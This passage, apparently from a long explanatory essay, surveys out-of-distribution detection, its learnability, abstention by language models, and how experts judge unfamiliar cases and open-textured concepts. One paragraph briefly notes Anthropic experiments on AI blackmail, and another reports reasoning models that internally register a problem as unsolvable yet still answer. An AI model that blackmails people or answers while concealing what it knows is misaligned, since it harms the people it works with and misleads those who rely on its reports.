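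Li and colleagues asked how much of the error a better detector could remove. They trained a simple classifier on the features of ordinary and foreign images, which a real detector could not do, and treated its remaining errors as unavoidable. Even for their largest network, these errors exceeded 5 per cent on a difficult collection. Much of the avoidable error came from features irrelevant to the task. Keeping only the feature directions that best separated a given foreign collection from the ordinary images raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average, but the best directions for one collection gave worse results on others.

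They also examined two common remedies that use foreign examples. The first, outlier exposure, trains the classifier to give every class the same probability on a sample of foreign images. It improved detection on most of their test collections, but it lowered accuracy by more than 10 per cent on altered images of familiar classes, which the classifier should still have recognised. The second adds a class for foreign inputs. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the foreign examples. The network rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

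Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, responds that some failures come from badly built tests. In one test, the class meant to be foreign was a type of document the network had been trained on, and the data that defined "ordinary" for the detector still included examples of it. The detector correctly treated these documents as familiar, so the AUROC was 32.6 per cent, well below chance. After Balachandran removed that class and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 91.1 per cent.

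This kind of mistake doesn't seem to explain the general problem. Balachandran checked 24 standard pairs of ordinary and foreign datasets, and only one, which was naturally difficult, showed the same warning signs. In 19 correctly built tests, a classifier given labelled foreign examples separated foreign inputs from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 87 to 100 per cent. Detectors without such examples did worse, which supports Li and colleagues' main point.

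A score that measures something else can still be useful, and accepting only 1.2 per cent of foreign plants is a good result. The objection matters most when foreign inputs share the features that the classifier uses. Detecting foreign inputs is also a separate task from detecting wrong answers, and a user may care more about wrong answers. According to *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026), methods designed to detect out-of-distribution inputs generally do worse at detecting a classifier's errors. A hospital that wants to catch wrong diagnoses should therefore test a detector on wrong diagnoses.

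### When detection can be learned

A detector is itself a classifier with two classes, inside and outside, but its training data normally contain examples of only the first. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when this is enough. In their framework, a learner receives labelled examples from the ordinary source. It then faces a mixture in which a share α of inputs comes from a foreign source it has never encountered. With every mistake counted equally, its error is

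error = (1 − α) × (share of ordinary inputs it gets wrong) + α × (share of foreign inputs it accepts)

Rejecting an ordinary input counts as an error. Detection is learnable if, given enough examples, some method brings the error as close as desired to the lowest achievable level for every pair of sources under consideration.

Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable if the two sources can be anything. One reason is that the sources may overlap, and an input that either could have produced doesn't reveal which one did. Even if overlap is ruled out, detection is learnable for standard neural networks and for detectors based on confidence or energy only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

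Digital images and coded patient records meet that condition, but the resulting guarantee has little practical value for large input spaces. Without further assumptions, any input missing from the training data might be exactly what the foreign source produces, so a safe learner has to reject it. If N different cases are real and equally common, the expected share not yet seen after n training cases is about e^(−n/N), so reducing needless rejections to 1 per cent takes about 4.6 × N training cases. For the 44 million thyroid cases that Colomb's rules allow, that would be about 200 million patients, or 20,000 years at the laboratory's rate. Real thyroid cases repeat far more often than this calculation assumes, but photographs almost never repeat.

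*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) looks for assumptions that would make detection learnable in more cases. It distinguishes a learner that can keep collecting examples until it has enough from one that must use the same number, fixed in advance, for every pair of sources. The table covers the case where the sources never overlap and inputs are points in a continuous space with at least two dimensions.

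| Further assumption | Can collect until it has enough | Number fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not learnable | Not learnable |
| Foreign inputs are more than a known distance τ from real ones | Learnable | Learnable if the size of the real region has a known limit |
| The density of one source changes gradually, at a known maximum rate | Learnable | Learnable if the size of the real region has a known limit |
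| The real region is convex | Not learnable | Not learnable |
| The real region is convex, with no probability concentrated on its edge | Learnable | Not learnable |

The result in the first row disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable whenever the class of rules is simple enough and one of its rules is exactly right.

In the method for the second row, the learner draws a ball of radius τ around every training example and accepts only inputs inside a ball. No foreign input can be that close to a real one, so the learner never accepts a foreign input. The balls gradually fill the real region, but the number needed grows exponentially with the dimension d. If the region is ten times as wide as τ in each dimension, covering it takes roughly 10ᵈ balls, or 10⁴³ when d is 43.

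If the region is convex, the learner can also safely accept everything in the convex hull of its training data. But Yousefzadeh found that every CIFAR-10 test image lies outside that hull in pixel space, so this rule would reject them all. Both methods also depend on a fact about the foreign source or the shape of the real region that training examples alone can't confirm.

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work on benchmarks because real data have some of these convenient properties. Results on Fi-ImageNet-1k fit that explanation, since detectors do badly on its images, which are deliberately close to ordinary ones.

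A developer who can't obtain foreign examples could instead limit how much of the input space the classifier accepts. The online essay *Open-Category Classification* proposes adding to the training loss a penalty that grows with the volume of input space assigned to known classes. For a decision tree, a program could calculate this volume exactly by counting the input combinations that reach each leaf. For a neural network, the program would have to estimate the volume, and the essay suggests doing this in a compressed space learned by an autoencoder. The essay reports no experiments. In pixel space the penalty would probably achieve little, because noise makes up nearly all the volume. A classifier could avoid almost the whole penalty by rejecting noise, while still accepting every foreign photograph.

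### Abstaining where the rules disagree

A learner can answer only when all the rules it considers that fit its training data give the same answer, and abstain otherwise. The inputs on which these rules agree form the agreement region. This method doesn't require the learner to judge where an input came from. If the correct rule is among those it considers, it makes no mistakes, even on inputs chosen by an opponent, but it may abstain on many of them.

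The task is easier when the learner has access to the test inputs, even without their labels. Goldwasser and colleagues developed this idea in 2020 as PQ learning, where P is the source of the training data and Q is the source of the test inputs. The learner needs to look for disagreement only on the test inputs it has received. Fang and colleagues point out that this requires the test data during training, and the guarantees they cite assume that some rule in the class is exactly right. The approach would suit a laboratory that can collect a batch of samples and process them overnight, but not a driverless car, which has to respond to each scene as it comes.

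Nobody can check every set of weights that fits a large neural network's training data, but developers can train several copies of the network and see whether they agree on an input. Disagreement is some evidence that the input lies outside the reliable region. The ResNets that D'Amour and colleagues trained disagreed about twice as often on ObjectNet pictures as on ordinary ones. Agreement is weaker evidence that the input lies inside, because copies trained on the same data can share a fault, such as relying on the ink marks around skin lesions.

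More training data can also make disagreement less useful for finding foreign inputs. Li and colleagues note that with unlimited ordinary data, a learner would become certain of its weights, even though foreign inputs would still exist. They tested this by training the last layer of a network to separate aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added ordinary training data, the estimated uncertainty in the layer's weights shrank and detection got worse.

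### Stated domains and unanswerable questions

Regulators sometimes accept computer models that predict a chemical's properties, such as its toxicity, from its structure. Developers are expected to describe the limits of such a model before anyone uses it. In 2004, the OECD agreed principles for validating these models, and one of them calls for a defined domain of applicability, which is a statement of which chemicals the model is meant for.

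A simple way to define the domain is to list the range of each property in the training data. A user can check a new chemical against these ranges without running the model, but the ranges have the same weakness as the prudence records. A molecule's weight and solubility may each be within range even though no training molecule had that combination. A domain can also be too narrow. In the materials tests described earlier, models often did well on compounds of an element missing from their training data, so a rule that excluded every new element would have rejected many correct predictions.

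A language model accepts any text, so no table of ranges could describe its domain. Developers therefore want the model itself to decline questions that it can't answer. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested this in 20 leading models, using 20 datasets that included questions with unknown answers, false premises, missing details or outdated information. They found that abstention was an unsolved problem and that larger models were hardly better at it. Additional training in reasoning made abstention worse by 24 per cent on average, even in mathematics and science, which this training covered.

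Many of these questions are not obviously out of distribution. A mathematics problem with one number left out looks much like the thousands of complete problems in a model's training data, so a detector for unfamiliar inputs might well accept it. The model has to detect that the problem has no definite answer.

Reasoning models may often detect that a problem can't be solved. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that their internal activity reflects whether a problem is solvable, but that they still try to answer when it isn't. Both studies tested models from 2025, so their figures don't show how often the much stronger models of late 2026 make the same mistake.

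The way developers score answers during training may be part of the cause. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and an abstention earn 0, guessing never lowers the score. Kang and colleagues used a rule for images that deducts 4 points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then gains p − 4(1 − p) points on average by answering, which is above zero only if p is more than 80 per cent. This rule encourages abstention on unanswerable questions only if training includes such questions or the model's confidence already falls on them.

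## What experts know outside the region, and whether there is a right answer there

When a classifier abstains, someone else, usually an expert, has to decide. Experts also supply many of the labels that developers use to train and test classifiers. Both arrangements rely on experts to give good answers on unfamiliar cases. But experts also learn from the cases they see, so they may be unreliable on the same cases as the classifier.

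### Reasons made for the case at hand

Paul Compton met this problem while maintaining Garvan ES1, the thyroid program. He recalls in *Situated cognition and knowledge acquisition research* (2013) that its knowledge base doubled in size over four years, while its accuracy rose from 96 to 99.7 per cent. Cutting errors from one case in 25 to about one in 330 therefore took roughly as much new material as the original program contained.

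*A philosophical basis for knowledge acquisition* (Compton and Jansen, 1990) proposed that experts make up their stated knowledge when they need to justify a judgement, rather than recalling a stored list of rules, and that what they say varies with the context. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) describes how an expert at the Garvan Institute would look at a case, make a recommendation and then, if asked, point to some features that supported it.

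Richards illustrates the consequences with animals. An expert says that a frog croaks and that a leopard has black spots. The next animal, a toad, croaks and has black spots. Either feature is enough to tell a frog from a leopard, but neither is a definition of the animal it describes. A program that treats "it croaks" as a rule for all animals applies the expert's remark to animals the expert wasn't thinking about. Colomb found that the thyroid rules extended to impossible patients in the same way.

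Experts can often give a better reason when they have cases to compare. In one version of ripple-down rules, the expert has to write a rule that separates a new case from all the relevant stored ones. Compton and colleagues were surprised to find that the rule was usually precise enough after the expert had looked at two or three stored cases. Experts evidently know more than they put in their first answer, but they need concrete cases to express it, and no cases arrive from outside the region of experience.

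The 1990 paper is also the source Compton and colleagues cite for their remark that experts turn speculative on unfamiliar data. The remark comes from years of working with experts, not from a count of right and wrong answers, so it doesn't show how much worse the experts become.

### Chess masters and shuffled pieces

Psychologists have measured a related effect in chess. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, showed three players a position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. Some positions came from real games, and others had the pieces from a real position moved to random squares. The table gives the average number of pieces each player placed correctly after one look.

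| Position | Beginner | Strong amateur | Master |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, middle of the game (24 to 26 pieces) | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Real, late in the game (12 to 15 pieces) | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| Random, with middle-game pieces | 3 | 2.5 | 2 |

Chase and Simon's explanation is that short-term memory holds only about five items, even for masters. A master remembers 20 pieces by seeing them as four or five familiar groups. Shuffling the pieces breaks up these groups, so the master has to remember separate pieces, like a beginner.

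Chase and Simon's memory test had only three players, and each saw only two random middle-game positions. In *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, Gobet and Simon (1996) collected 13 experiments and found that the strongest group remembered more of the random positions than the weakest group in every experiment except Chase and Simon's. If skill made no difference, the strongest group would do better in at least 12 of 13 experiments about once in 600 attempts.

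Chess players rated 400 points higher (enough that they should score about 91 per cent of the points in a match) remembered roughly five more pieces from real positions but only one more from random positions. Gobet and Simon think that a few familiar groups of pieces appear by chance even in random positions, and that stronger players recognise more of them because they know more groups. Their computer model also did better on random positions as it learned more groups from real games.

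Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, looked for the same effect in other fields, including music, computer programming and sport. Experts recalled random material better than novices in 49 of 55 experiments. Across the 28 groups with enough data, the correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41, or 0.29 after correcting for weak results that researchers may not have published. At 0.29, expertise accounts for only about 8 per cent of the variation in recall. The results for sport were too uncertain to establish an effect.

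Musicians kept the largest advantage, with a correlation of 0.69. Sala and Gobet suspect that the music tests were less random than the others. One set of experiments used five notes, each at one of nine heights, which allows only 9⁵ = 59,049 patterns, whereas 25 chess pieces can occupy about 4 × 10¹⁷ different sets of squares. When the space is small, a random case is more likely to resemble a real one.

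These experiments tested memory, but an expert labeling a case doesn't normally have to reproduce it after seeing it for five seconds. A master who can't remember a random position may still find a good move in it, given a board and enough time. The master does lose the ability to take in the position at a glance, so labels that experts assign quickly should lose the most accuracy.

### When an expert's judgement deserves trust

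Daniel Kahneman studied errors of judgement, while Gary Klein studied skilled decisions by people such as fire commanders. Kahneman and Klein (2009) report in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that they mostly agreed, although they had expected not to. They trust an expert's intuition if the environment provides reliable cues and the expert has had enough opportunity to learn them.

Nurses in newborn intensive care can meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive. Long-term political forecasting fails the first condition, and a study found experienced forecasters no more accurate than untrained newspaper readers. Firefighters can fail the second when a skyscraper fire involves unexpected damage to the heat shielding around the building's supports. Steel behaves regularly in a fire, but the firefighters have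 had no chance to learn the signs.

Experts develop skill only where they have had an opportunity to learn, which limits them to something like Colomb's region of experience, and their confidence is a poor guide to where that region ends. According to Kahneman and Klein, how sure people feel often depends on whether their information is consistent, even if it is poor, and people can't tell a skilled intuition from a bad guess by how sure they feel. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt certain that he could tell how they would perform, and he still felt certain after statistics showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value.

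People can also be expert in only some parts of their own job. Auditors who are good at checking hard figures such as unpaid invoices may be much worse at noticing signs of fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the rule. The same set of accounts can therefore be within an auditor's experience for one question and outside it for another.

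Experts notice when a case is strange, an ability that classifiers often lack. Kahneman and Klein count this as a sign of expertise. Compton and colleagues add that even a trainee may sense that a problem is beyond them, while a program that outperforms the trainee on ordinary cases does not detect this. A doctor who reads that a male patient is pregnant will question the record before interpreting any hormone levels. This response is more useful than any of the thyroid program's labels, but a developer who asks the doctor only to choose a label won't see it.

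A sense of strangeness can also be a false alarm. Chase and Simon's master complained of positions that looked "unreasonable", although they came from real games, some between weaker players than he was used to. And an expert gets no warning when an unfamiliar problem looks ordinary, as a skilful fraud would.

### When there is an answer to find

Whether experts can help with an unfamiliar case also depends on the question. Some questions have a correct answer that an expert can work out. *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992) suggests that skilled people who meet an entirely new situation reason from a theory of the subject, much as beginners do. A doctor who has never seen a certain combination of thyroid results can still reason from how the hormones regulate one another.

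For such cases, a classifier's error rate outside the region is well defined, and developers can measure it by giving experts a sample and plenty of time. At ten minutes a case, 300 cases would take 50 hours. But no natural source supplies cases from outside the region, so somebody has to decide how to choose them. Random combinations, rare but possible patients, and an opponent's best attacks would give three different error rates.

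In other cases, a correct answer exists but nobody knows it. A newly made chemical is either toxic at a given dose or not, even if no chemist can tell from its structure. The classifier still has an error rate, but we can't measure it by comparing the classifier's answers with experts' guesses. Suppose there are two possible labels and experts choose the right one 60 per cent of the time. A perfect classifier would agree with them on 60 per cent of cases. A classifier that was right 90 per cent of the time, with errors unrelated to theirs, would agree on 58 per cent. One that always gave the same answer as the experts would be wrong on 40 per cent of cases.

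Collecting more opinions helps if the experts' mistakes are independent. The majority of 101 such experts, each right 60 per cent of the time, would be right about 98 per cent of the time. Some mistakes are independent. Kahneman and Klein describe a study in which 29 clinicians used personality tests to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. A simple statistical model of each clinician's judgements was almost always more accurate than the clinician, apparently because it applied the same weights every time. But experts who trained on similar cases are likely to make the same mistakes about unfamiliar cases, and a vote can't remove shared mistakes.

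The outcome itself, such as the result of a toxicity test or a later blood test, is a better source of labels. But even outcomes can be misleading if the prediction influences them. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he gave them the disease. Nearly every prediction came true, so his records would have counted as excellent training data by the usual standard.

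### When the concept gives no answer

Some questions have no correct answer. In his 1945 paper *Verifiability*, the philosopher Friedrich Waismann gave the example of an animal that looks and behaves like a cat but later grows gigantic, or comes back to life after dying. People know how to use the word "cat", but their use of it doesn't settle whether this animal is one. Waismann called this feature of concepts open texture. A definition can settle the doubts people have thought of, but there will always be others.

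The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law. A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers an ordinary car, but it may be unclear whether it covers roller skates or an electric toy car. Hart argued that the people who make a rule can't foresee every combination of facts. When an unforeseen one arises, a judge has to choose whether the rule applies, in light of its purpose, and so helps to make the law.

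Even chess has cases like this. If 14 of the pieces in a shuffled position are pawns, about 99 per cent of arrangements put at least one pawn on the first or last row, where no pawn can stand in a real game. The rule that a pawn may advance two squares on its first move was written for pawns that start on the second row, and players have never had to decide whether it also applies to a pawn on the first row.

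A concept can also fail because it combines several qualities that usually occur together. Suppose two people learn the word "happy" from examples in which people who are satisfied with life also have pleasant feelings. Without realising it, one person gives satisfaction twice as much weight as feelings, and the other does the reverse. Both will say that someone who scores 9 out of 10 on both qualities is happier than someone who scores 2 on both. But if Anna scores 9 for satisfaction and 6 for feelings, and Ben scores 6 and 9, the first person will say Anna is happier, with a weighted average of 8 to Ben's 7, and the second will say Ben is happier, by the same margin. The examples they learned from can't show which of them has the right concept of happiness.

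Moral concepts may behave in the same way. The theory that people should maximise pleasure and the theory that they should respect consent both imply that robbery is wrong and that most gifts to charity are good. But they imply opposite verdicts on secretly drugging a whole population to make it content, and someone who draws on both theories may find neither verdict acceptable. The question has no right answer only if morality depends on people's concepts. Philosophers who believe in moral facts independent of those concepts would say that an answer exists, whether or not anyone knows it.

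Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, described a similar problem in 2020, which he called model splintering. A system's goals or categories can make sense in one description of the world but become ambiguous when the system moves to a more detailed description, or to conditions where features that used to occur together no longer do. More information about the new situation won't necessarily help, because the old description never specified which features mattered.

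The usual definition of error does not apply to a question without an answer, because there is no correct label to compare with the classifier's. In Colomb's terms, the concept is itself a partial function, meaning that it is defined for only some inputs. Suppose a test has 100 unfamiliar cases, of which 70 have a correct label, and the classifier gets 7 of those wrong. Its error rate is 10 per cent on the cases with an answer. On the full test, it could be anywhere from 7 to 37 per cent, depending on which labels someone assigns to the other 30.

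| Unfamiliar case | Error rate | What more expert labels provide |
|---|---|---|
| An expert can work out the answer | Measurable, once someone chooses how to sample | Knowledge the classifier can learn |
| An answer exists but nobody knows it | Exists, but expert labels can't establish it | Guesses, which may share the same mistakes |
| The concept settles no answer | Undefined | Decisions about how to extend the concept |

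Labels can still be worth collecting when the concept doesn't determine a right answer. A park authority could decide that skateboards count as vehicles, and a classifier could then learn and apply that decision. But if six out of ten people call a skateboard a vehicle, the majority label records a preference, and training on it as a fact would hide the disagreement. Developers who keep all ten answers can at least tell which cases someone with authority needs to decide.

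### Extending concepts by reasons

When a concept doesn't settle a new case, people ask what the concept is for and extend it accordingly, so a system might learn to do the same. For example, doctors once had little need to distinguish the end of heartbeat and breathing from the end of brain function, because each soon followed the other. Ventilators then kept some patients' hearts and lungs working after their brains had irreversibly stopped. In 1968, a committee at Harvard argued that such patients should count as dead, and laws in many countries have since adopted some version of that view.

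Dreyfus and Dreyfus give a reason to doubt that a network would extend concepts as people do. They retell what they call a legend about an early network trained to detect tanks among trees. It did well on test photographs from the original batches but failed on new ones. The original photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to detect shadows. Judged as a shadow detector, it had generalised perfectly well. Puzzles that ask for the next number in a sequence also have more than one possible solution, but most people share a sense of which is reasonable. Dreyfus and Dreyfus conclude that a network would need a brain's size, structure and initial connections, as well as a human upbringing, to share that sense.

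Language models have since weakened this objection, because their training text includes a vast number of arguments about how to treat new cases. The Anthropic experiments described earlier also support the idea that a system can learn from reasons, since examples of good behaviour worked much better when they included better reasons. But the tests resembled those examples, and people broadly agree that blackmail is wrong, so the results provide little evidence about cases where people's own principles diverge.

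If experts make up reasons to justify each judgement, as in Compton and Jansen's account, a system that learns from those reasons may become good at justifying any answer. Richards's croaking frog is an example of a reason that works for known cases but fails on the next one. Ripple-down rules deal with this by having the expert say what distinguishes two particular cases, and a developer could collect reasons about unfamiliar cases in the same way. The developer could then check whether the system's stated reason for one decision predicts its decisions on other new cases.

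People who reason consistently may still reach different answers. New Jersey law counts the loss of all brain function as death, except for people who reject that standard on religious grounds. A system that had learned every argument on both sides could explain the disagreement, but someone would still have to tell it which rule applies.
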